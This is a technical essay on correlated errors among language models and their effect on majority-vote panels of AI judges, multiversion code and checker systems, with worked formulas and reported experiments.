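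Most of these failures came from one step in the geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several agent systems (the software through which a model writes and runs code). Ron and colleagues could calculate a failure correlation for 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

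Letting three programs vote lowered the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, but most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. That program had failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged only 173 failures.

The students of the 1980s also made geometry mistakes, and they had not been trained on web data. Separately written programs can therefore fail together without shared training data. Shared data may still have contributed in the newer experiment, since the models could have learned the circle mistake from the same faulty code, but the experiment can't establish whether it did.

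Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, with three wordings of the request. They then checked whether two programs for the same problem failed the same tests. On average, the overlap was about two standard deviations higher than it would be if the programs failed independently. This can't be explained by some problems being harder than others, because each comparison was between programs for the same problem, but it can be explained by some of that problem's tests being harder than others.

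Nogueira and colleagues then calculated how much a vote among three programs would gain, as a share of the gain if the programs failed independently. The share was 27% if all three programs came from the same model and 44% if they came from at least two models. Varying the programming language helped less (from 37% to 44%), and varying the wording of the request hardly helped (from 41% to 44%). Using different models therefore removes part of the dependence, but more than half of the possible gain is still missing. After reading roughly 650 of the faulty programs, they found that even programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

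### When different methods find different questions hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same population of programmers. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the result to versions written by deliberately different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If methods $A$ and $B$ each have their own difficulty function, the chance that both versions fail is, in the form given by Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*,

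$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance of the two models' error rates replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose the second model is wrong on 18% of the questions that are easy for the first and 2% of those that are hard for the first. Each model is still wrong on 10% overall, but both are wrong on only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If the same questions are hard for both models, the formula gives 1.64% again.

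A second checker is most useful when it does well on the questions the first tends to get wrong. The positive error correlations in most comparisons suggest that language models from different companies seldom complement each other this way. These correlations don't show whether the models fail on the same questions because those questions are hard for any solver or because the models learned similar things.

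### Removing difficulty from the correlation

Several researchers have tried to answer this by estimating how hard each question is and looking for shared errors that difficulty doesn't explain. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each model $j$ an ability $s_j$ and each question $i$ two numbers:

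$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is right on question } i) = \Phi(a_i s_j + d_i)$$

The number $d_i$ is higher for easier questions, $a_i$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted these numbers to the answers, subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and correlated the remainders between models. If difficulty and ability explained all the shared errors, these correlations should be about zero.

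They applied this to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. When they treated all questions as equally hard, the models' remainders were strongly and positively correlated. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. They also fitted a separate difficulty to each answer option, so a tempting wrong option also counted as difficulty.

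Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reports a similar result for 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between models was 0.498, and the median correlation between residuals after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. Because these are different measures, the drop between them exaggerates the effect of the adjustment by an unknown amount. Only 4% of model pairs shared enough questions to compare. In a newer test, ten models answered the same 1,500 questions, and a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

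Both analyses estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so they can mistake a shared misconception for a hard question. This limits what can be concluded from their results, which seem to suggest that models share few mistakes beyond those that hard questions cause. Suppose every model has learned the wrong date for a treaty. The fitting procedure uses only the fact that they all failed, so it rates the question as very hard and treats the failure as expected, and the remainders don't show the shared misconception. If 95 of 100 people knew the date, an analysis based on human answers would classify the question as easy, and the models' joint failure would stand out.

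The problem is worse for averages over all the models. The procedure chooses each question's difficulty so that the expected number of wrong answers roughly matches the actual number. The remainders for each question then add up to about zero, so negative correlations between some models have to offset positive ones between others. If the remainders add up to exactly zero and have the same variance for all $m$ models, the average correlation is always $-1/(m-1)$, or −0.014 for 72 models, however many misconceptions they share. An average near zero is therefore weak evidence that models fail independently. The method is better at finding pairs that are more alike than the rest.

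Jo and colleagues demonstrated this weakness themselves. When they estimated the questions' difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors looked almost unrelated. As they added models from other companies, the same OpenAI models looked more and more alike. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, a simpler kind of prediction program, that they trained to predict people's incomes. They also proved that a flexible enough description of the questions can fully explain any pattern of shared errors. They concluded that they could not tell whether the models on one of the leaderboards were independent or so similar that the adjustment hid their similarity.

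Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring each question's difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about it. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the gap between the actual accuracy of a panel of nine judges and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. With a finer division by difficulty, it explained 13–34%.

Human difficulty has the opposite weakness, because people and models often struggle with different questions. *RIDE* (2025) compared the error rates of 35 models on mathematics questions with human difficulty ratings and found a rank correlation of only 0.34. For exam questions, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 between the probability models gave the correct answer and the share of people who chose it. Those correlations are for the set of questions where models and people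 matched best.

Adjusting for how hard questions are for people leaves in whatever is hard for language models in particular. Some of that difficulty may come from their training data and some from how they work, such as splitting words and numbers into tokens. Estimating difficulty from models' answers probably removes too much of the shared error, and estimating it from people's answers probably removes too little.

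Another approach is to look for questions that two models both get wrong but most others answer correctly. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, did this for 18 models from six families. For each pair, they measured a question's difficulty by how many of the other 16 models got it wrong, and gave easier questions more weight. They found statistically significant dependence. Their method would still count a misconception shared by all 18 models as difficulty, but not one shared by only two or three. Ordinary difficulty probably explains some of the dependence they found, since 16 models give only a rough estimate of how hard a question is.

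### Faulty answer keys and tempting wrong answers

A question with a wrong answer key works like an extremely hard question, because every model that answers correctly loses the point. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of a test's questions and all the models lose the point on those, while on the rest they make independent mistakes 5% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's formula then gives an error correlation of 0.28. About 89% of the apparent joint errors come from the faulty questions, and on those questions the models also give the same answer, which is correct but marked wrong.

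For weaker models, which miss 30% of the sound questions, the same faulty key produces a correlation of only 0.04. Faulty keys can make accurate models look more alike than weaker ones even if no models share real mistakes. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues found that pairs of accurate models agree more often than weaker pairs when both models are wrong.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* had 15 models estimate quantities and found that errors in the answer key had little effect on the results. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions for possible errors in the key, and leaving them out changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. We would expect this from the calculation above, since the models were weak. They came within about a factor of three of the true value on only 12–34% of the questions, so they made far more mistakes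 than the key contained.

These models also tended to pull their estimates towards about a million, guessing too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. People make similar errors when judging magnitudes. Guessing near the middle is reasonable for anyone who is unsure, so two models could share this habit without having read any of the same text. But this habit explained only about 17% of the variation across questions in a typical model's average error.

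On multiple-choice tests, a tempting wrong option can make models agree for similar reasons. If one option results from forgetting to carry a digit, two solvers who forget will both choose it, even if they learned from different sources. Tieman and Markou estimated how tempting an option is from other models' answers, as did Kuai and colleagues. This method has the same weakness as model-based difficulty, since an option may be popular because all the models learned the same myth. Using people's wrong answers instead would help only partly, because people repeat the same myths.

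*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested twelve models on questions in which a prominent detail points to the wrong answer. For each pair of models, it measured overlap by dividing the number of questions both missed by the number at least one missed. The weaker models with published weights overlapped most, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the others. The paper attributes this to both ability and training. Ability alone could produce much of the pattern, because overlap rises with the error rate even when models fail independently. Two such models have an overlap of 0.67 if each fails on 80% of questions, and 0.11 if each fails on 20%.

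### Does shared text cause shared mistakes?

Two models' predictions could be closely correlated even if the models shared no training documents. If each model learned the probabilities of English perfectly from separate text, they would make the same predictions.

Two models can learn many of the same mistakes even if they share no training pages. Suppose 70% of the web pages that mention a popular myth repeat it as fact, and two developers train on separate random halves of the web. About 70% of the mentions in each half will still be false, so both models may well learn the myth. Removing overlap between training sets could matter much more for a rare error that appears in only one source, since a model can't copy an error from a page it never saw.

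Bommasani and colleagues (2022) and Toups and colleagues (2023) studied the broader component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that models built from the same components, such as datasets or base models, are more likely to have correlated outputs. Kim and colleagues tested this hypothesis with a regression and found that models with the same developer or base architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that errors were more correlated within model families than between them.

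These comparisons fit the hypothesis but don't show which component is responsible. Models from one company may share training text, the way they split words, post-training examples and the tests their developers try to improve on. Even unrelated models agreed on wrong answers far more often than random guessing would produce, so a shared developer or architecture can explain only part of the agreement.

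Some pairs of models are too similar for question difficulty to be a good explanation. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave almost identical wrong answers. If those answers were just generally plausible, other models would have chosen them too, so this pair probably shares something that most pairs don't. The two models could have the same base model or have been trained on the same answers, but the test results don't show which.

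To isolate a cause, researchers can train models that differ in only one respect. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 models, six for each of three designs, on the same text in the same order and with the same tokenizer. Models of the same design differed only in random seed, which sets a model's random starting point. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or more across both seeds and designs.

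The shared text may not have caused this agreement. After 80 steps the models had read only about 42 million tokens, 2% of their training text, and probably knew little more than how common different words are. Those frequencies are similar in any large collection of ordinary English, so models trained on separate collections might agree nearly as well. Michaelov and colleagues also found that models trained on a different collection, The Pile, went through the same phases of learning. Those models also differed in size and length of training, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The study measured predictions in general rather than mistakes.

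A direct test would vary only the amount of training text that two models share. A researcher could train pairs of models on collections of equal size that have 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of their documents in common, with several random seeds for each, and count the questions that both models get wrong. The test should include both widespread myths and errors planted in only a few documents. If overlap matters mainly for rare errors, reducing it should remove many shared mistakes about the planted errors but few about the myths. Pairs trained on different kinds of text, such as books for one model and web pages for the other, would also help, because two random halves of one collection are very similar even when they share no documents.

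### Distillation and post-training

A model can also learn mistakes from another model. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. If the teacher is wrong, the training rewards the student for making the same mistake, even if the student's other data contains the right answer. Models could therefore share mistakes even if their web data doesn't overlap. A model may also learn another's mistakes unintentionally, when its training data includes web pages the other model wrote.

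A model trained on another model's outputs may inherit its mistakes. Kuai and colleagues cite research showing that such a student's outputs often retain traces of its teacher, and they note that model-written examples are widely used in post-training. Zhang found that distilled models had representations very close to those of their originals. These findings don't show how many mistakes a student inherits. To measure that, a researcher could train one model on a teacher's answers and another on human answers to the same questions, then compare how often each repeats the teacher's mistakes on new questions.

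Post-training may also make models more alike, because developers often use similar methods and aim for similar behaviour. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions than among other models. This is suggestive, but the two groups may also differ in other ways, so comparing each model before and after post-training would provide better evidence.

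A shared tendency can cause joint errors without raising the error correlation. Gorbett and colleagues found that models asked to judge claims often said yes too readily. If two such models each accept 60% of false claims and their errors are otherwise independent, 36% of false claims will be accepted by both, so the pair is a poor check even though the error correlation is zero. Post-training that rewards agreeable answers might produce this tendency, though the experiment did not test the cause.

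Developers who correct their models on the same test questions could also make the models' mistakes more correlated. Popov and Littlewood point out that testing can make programs more reliable while making their remaining failures more alike. Suppose each of two programs has a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes it fail on a certain input, and a set of tests has a 50% chance of exposing that fault so that the programmer can fix it. After testing, each program has a 5% chance of failing on that input. If the programmers use separate sets of tests, the chance that both programs fail is 0.25%. If they use the same set, the tests miss the fault in both programs half the time, and the chance that both fail is 0.5%. Language models tuned to do well on the same public benchmarks might be left with the same untested weaknesses.

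### Which shared mistakes another model can remove

Someone who only wants to know whether a second model will catch an error doesn't need to know why models make the same mistakes. As Knight and Leveson wrote of their programs, what matters in operation is that they fail on the same input. The cause does matter when deciding how to improve the check.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. If the questions vary in difficulty as in the earlier example, both models would be wrong on 1.64% of questions even if they had learned entirely different things. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate one from another developer could therefore reduce shared errors by at most 2.36 percentage points, unless different questions were hard for the new model. The reduction would be smaller if the new model had learned the same popular myths. For real models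 this division is uncertain, because estimates of difficulty depend heavily on whose answers are used.

Training on different data is most likely to help with errors that come from particular documents or from imitating a particular model. For questions that are hard for language models generally, a more accurate second model or a checker that works differently would help. For example, a checker that runs a program on test inputs may catch a geometry mistake that two models miss when they only read the code. Littlewood and Miller described this situation, in which what is hard for one method is easy for another.

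Some shared errors can be fixed by correcting a wrong answer key or rewriting an ambiguous request, rather than by adding another model. Ron and colleagues traced some of the failures in their experiment to the specification's ambiguous description of angles. More programs written from the same specification could fail in the same way.

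## How many independent votes a panel contains

Panels of AI judges often settle disagreements by majority vote. The classic argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. Voters choose between two alternatives, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

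Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If five independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Nine voters reach 90% and 25 reach 98%. If the voters always made the same mistakes, a panel of any size would stay at 70%.

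Keeping voters apart doesn't make their errors independent, just as writing programs separately doesn't. If we apply the theorem separately to each kind of question, we hold fixed whatever the voters share, and their remaining errors might then be independent. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, some kinds of question mislead most voters, and on those a larger panel is more likely to be wrong than a small one.

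For example, suppose each voter is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions, which make up nine tenths of the total, and 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. One voter is right on 75% of all questions. A majority vote of nine gets 98% of the ordinary questions right but 10% of the misleading ones, or 89% overall. Adding more voters can't raise this much above 90%, because a very large panel gets nearly every misleading question wrong.

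### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters who would provide as much information as a panel of correlated ones. It is calculated from the variance, across questions, of the share of voters who are wrong. This share stays fairly close to the voters' usual error rate when their errors are independent, but correlated errors can move it from almost none of the voters on one question to almost all of them on another.

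Suppose there are $k$ voters, each score has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of voters has error correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of the scores consists of $k$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Averaging divides it by $k^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)$$

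For $n$ independent voters the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $k$ turns this into

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k}$$

Adding voters shrinks the term $(1-\rho)/k$ but never brings it to zero, so for any positive correlation below 1 the effective number of votes stays below $1/\rho$. With nine voters and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, and the upper limit is 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

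| Voters (ρ = 0.391) | Effective votes |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 2.44 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) similarly found that when several sources give estimates, dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on that number tend to be "remarkably low".

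The ceiling applies when each new voter is as correlated with the others as the existing voters are with each other. A voter whose errors are less correlated with theirs could raise it.

The effective number also describes the average of the votes, which isn't enough to predict how often the majority is right. The table shows two invented panels of three voters answering 100 questions.

| | First panel | Second panel |
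|---|---:|---:|
| All three right | 40 | 20 |
| Exactly two right | 0 | 60 |
| Exactly one right | 60 | 0 |
| None right | 0 | 20 |
| Questions each voter gets right | 60 | 60 |
| Questions the majority gets right | 40 | 80 |

If each voter is the odd one out equally often, each pair is wrong together on 20 questions in both panels, so both have an error correlation of 0.17 and 2.25 effective votes. But the majority is right twice as often in the second panel as in the first, where it does worse than any single member. A low effective number of votes is a reason to distrust a panel's size, but we still need to score the panel's verdicts to know how accurate it is.

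### Nine judges on four tests

Kohli, a researcher at Apple, did both in May 2026 with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

Three of the four tests are about inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item in these three tests had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The 1,000 items from each dataset were split equally among those with low, moderate and high disagreement between people. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses to a request, and the answer key is fixed.

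| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The predictions in the last row come from simulated votes. Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label when a particular label was correct, then drew the judges' votes independently at those rates and took the most common label. The prediction for MNLI is 94%, although the average judge was right only 67.5% of the time and Condorcet's theorem would give 87%. It is higher because MNLI has three labels, so wrong votes can split and the right label can win with four votes out of nine.

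For the inference tests, the simulated judges also made more errors on items that people disagreed about, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This preserved each judge's error rate and the effect of human-rated difficulty, but the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Most of the dependence therefore comes from something other than human-rated difficulty.

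All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was wrong on 37% of the items where the judges disagreed. But if a company skipped human review whenever all nine judges agreed, about one in eleven of the unreviewed labels would be wrong on a test like this.

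The effective number on MNLI barely changed, staying between 2.15 and 2.18, when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the judges' answers more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, lowered the effective number to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. The two OpenAI judges had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta judges 0.435, only slightly above the cross-family average of 0.389. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families:

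- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603)
- GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.588)
- Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564)

When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for all possible panels of seven. Kohli attributes this to the best judges' tendency to fail on the same hard items. This fits the earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

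### How much depends on the answer key

It is debatable whether many of the "errors" on the inference tests are failures, because a good number of people gave the same answers. When all nine judges missed an MNLI item, an average of 35% of the human labels matched the panel's answer. Most of these items came from the third of items with the most human disagreement.

Ambiguity can't explain the whole result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Errors were also more correlated on RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key, than on any of the inference tests.

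The comparison with people is weaker. Kohli estimates that human panels contain 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the inference tests, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels for each item independently from the distribution of its 100 human labels. The simulated people therefore share errors only because some items are hard for people in general, whereas a real team with the same training might share more. The answer key also comes from those 100 labels, so if most people misread a sentence, their mistake counts as the correct answer.

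In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement with 32 judges, including newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. On the same three inference datasets, the panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, no more than Kohli had found with fewer than a third as many judges.

Li and colleagues also compared how the panel's votes were divided among the labels with how the 100 people's votes were, instead of treating the most common human label as the only right answer. If 60, 30 and 10 people had chosen the three labels, a panel that split in the same proportions would have no error. They then calculated how many people, drawn at random for each item, would match the full human distribution as well as the panel did. The 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. By extrapolation, an unlimited number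 of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. Another of their measures, which captures how varied the judges' errors are but not how well they cancel out, gave 4.2 to 6.5. An effective number is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the panel is supposed to get right.

The choice of judges mattered more than adding similar ones to a panel. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with less accurate but less similar judges. In every case, some replacement made the panel more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose the replacements using the same items they used to measure the improvement, so the gains might be smaller on new items.

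### Counting the votes differently

A majority vote treats all judges alike, so a better way of combining their answers might recover some of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried three other ways of combining them.

The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, needs no answer key. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate how often each judge confuses one label with another. It then uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. The calculation assumes that judges' errors are independent given the true label. If most judges share a mistake, the method can treat the mistake as correct and rate the judges who made it as reliable. On MNLI it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about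 a tenth of the gap to the accuracy of independent voting.

Accuracy weighting gives more accurate judges' votes more weight. Kohli set the weights from each judge's accuracy on one part of the data and applied them to another. This added 0.2 percentage points on MNLI and nothing on the other three tests. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so their votes had nearly equal weight and the outcome rarely changed.

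Correlation-based weighting gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with those of others. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, closing about a fifth of the gap, but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli suspects that the weights partly reflected chance patterns in the sample, which is plausible because the method must estimate 36 pairwise correlations for nine judges.

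Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. The experiments don't establish a limit that strict. Giving the best judge all the weight is a weighting scheme, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Identifying the best judge requires an answer key, but so do accuracy weighting and correlation-based weighting.

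In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried to model the errors that judges share. They treat each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and confounders, which are other influences that affect several judges at once, such as the answer's length or style. They use the way the judges' scores vary together to separate direct links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many of them. By default, they assume the strongest hidden factor is quality and use it to estimate how good each answer is.

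The researchers tested two versions of CARE, CARE-SVD and CARE-Tensor, on 12 benchmarks, with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On the six benchmarks with numerical scores, CARE-SVD always had the lowest error. Its largest reported improvement was a 26.8% reduction in error compared with majority voting. Simple averaging also beat majority voting on that benchmark, and CARE-SVD's error was only about 9% lower than averaging's. On the six benchmarks that required a choice between two options, CARE-Tensor beat every older method on five. Its accuracy in choosing the better of two summaries was 81%, compared with 72% for the best alternative.

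Kohli did not test CARE but expects it to face the same limit as the other methods, because judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different ones. This objection is weak, since CARE can also represent influences that affect judges from every family. A more serious problem is that CARE treats the strongest hidden factor as quality by default, and that factor could be a misconception shared by nearly all the judges. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when this assumption may not hold. Their judges had at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much CARE would improve a panel of stronger models.

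### When a panel beats a single judge

The best judge in Kohli's experiment matched or beat the panel on every test, but someone choosing in advance wouldn't know which judge that was. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. On MNLI, the panel scored 72.0%, 4.5 percentage points above the average judge. A panel may be a sensible choice when there are no labelled examples, but with a few hundred it may be better to test the judges and keep the most accurate one.

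An influential earlier result seems to contradict Kohli's. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) was a better judge than GPT-4, at less than a seventh of the cost. The table shows, for one set of tests, how closely the judges agreed with human graders on whether an answer to a question matched a reference answer. Agreement is measured by Cohen's κ, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

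| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best small judge | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4 but was about as good as its own best member, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did slightly better. Both results can hold because Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with an outside judge, whereas Kohli compared a panel with its best member. Much of the panel's advantage came from having judges that suited the task, at which GPT-4 was weak. On Natural Questions, all three small models beat GPT-4 individually, and telling it not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725.

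The panel had a larger advantage when the task was to rank chatbots. Its ranking correlated at 0.92 with the one based on human votes, compared with 0.88 for the best small judges and 0.82 for GPT-4. On one question-answering test, each model in Verga and colleagues' panel got its most generous score when it judged itself. Combining judges can dilute a bias that only one of them has, but it can't remove an error they all make.

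A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than any of its members. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three prompts each to make 21 judges, which checked whether product descriptions supported statements about the products, such as the colour of a laptop stand. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Yet the majority was right on 95.2% of items, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average one. An expert checked 100 of the unanimous verdicts and overturned none, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

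These figures probably overstate the panel's accuracy. Amazon's researchers generated each item with an intended label and accepted that label without human review when the majority agreed with it, which happened for 89% of the items. Scarinci and colleagues estimate from an audit that about 2.4% of the accepted labels are wrong. On those items, the panel gets credit for a wrong answer, and a judge that correctly disagreed is marked wrong. Correcting the labels could eliminate the panel's lead, but only if the best judge was right on at least about half of the mislabeled items.

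The lead is compatible with the low effective number, because panels with the same average correlation can differ in how often the majority is right. When SynthAVE judges made the same mistake, there may have been few enough of them for the others to outvote. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three different models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models.

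## When every model fails on the same question

A majority vote can correct a mistake if most of the panel avoids it. A rule that stops the work when any checker flags a mistake needs only one checker to detect it. Neither rule helps when every model is wrong. The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

### The ceiling on votes and selection

A system that returns one of several models' answers might take a vote, send each question to the model that seems best suited to it (routing), or use a cheap model first and a better one only if the first model's confidence seems low. Whichever method it uses, it has no right answer to return when every model is wrong. Chen points out that its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A perfect selector, which returns a right answer whenever any model gives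 one, would reach this limit.

A system that votes among models or routes questions between them can improve on the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In Chen's test of 67 models on mathematics, the best model was wrong on 16.4% of the questions and every model was wrong on the same 5.2%, so no such system could have gained more than 11.2 percentage points. A company can calculate this limit from one set of graded answers before it builds the system.

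The limit doesn't apply to systems that combine parts of several answers into a new one or pass doubtful cases to a person. For checkers that only accept or reject, β among defective items is the share of defects that every checker accepts, which is also the share missed by a rule that stops an item when any checker objects.

A low β means at least one model usually answers correctly, but the system still has to identify that answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a shared mistake could easily win the vote.

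Chen had similar trouble with routing. On a mix of easier tests, perfectly choosing among 15 models for each question would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but none of the four routers Chen tried reliably improved accuracy. One router, GPT-5-mini, received a description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the best overall model.

### Why pairwise correlations don't determine β

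Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong half the time. The table shows three ways their errors could be distributed. The second and third come from Chen's proof that pairwise correlations can't determine β.

| Pattern of errors | Any two models both wrong | All three wrong (β) | Majority wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Exactly one or all three wrong | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
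| None or exactly two wrong | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

In the second pattern, four outcomes are equally likely: only A is wrong, only B is wrong, only C is wrong, or all three are wrong. Each model is wrong in two of the four outcomes, and any two models are both wrong in one. Since 1/4 is 1/2 × 1/2, the errors of any two models are uncorrelated. In the third pattern, the four equally likely outcomes are different: no model is wrong, only A and B are wrong, only A and C are wrong, or only B and C are wrong. The errors of any two models are again uncorrelated, but all three models never fail together.

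Comparing these models two at a time would give identical results for all three patterns. Tetrachoric correlations wouldn't distinguish the patterns either, since they also depend only on pairs. The third pattern has the lowest β but the least accurate majority vote, so a group can work very well under a rule that stops on any objection and very badly under majority voting.

The uncertainty is also large at more realistic error rates. If three checkers each miss 10% of defects and every pair misses 4% together, all three could miss anywhere from 0% to 4%. At the low end, each checker misses 4% with one partner, a different 4% with the other, and 2% alone. At the high end, all three pairs miss the same 4%.

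### A common cause of failure

A few questions that no model can answer are enough to make β much higher than the correlations suggest. Suppose 2% of questions defeat every model, and on the rest each model errs independently 8% of the time. With $m$ models,

$$\beta = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.08^m$$

Each model is wrong on 9.84% of the questions, and any two are both wrong on 2.63%, so the error correlation is only 0.19. By the formula for effective votes, five such models are equivalent to about 2.9 independent ones. Three independent models with this error rate would all fail on about 0.1% of the questions, but the five models all fail on 2.0%.

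The table compares this with independent errors and with the hidden-score model, in which all the language models share one normally distributed difficulty. The hidden-score figures use a correlation of 0.405 between hidden scores, which reproduces the 2.63% for pairs.

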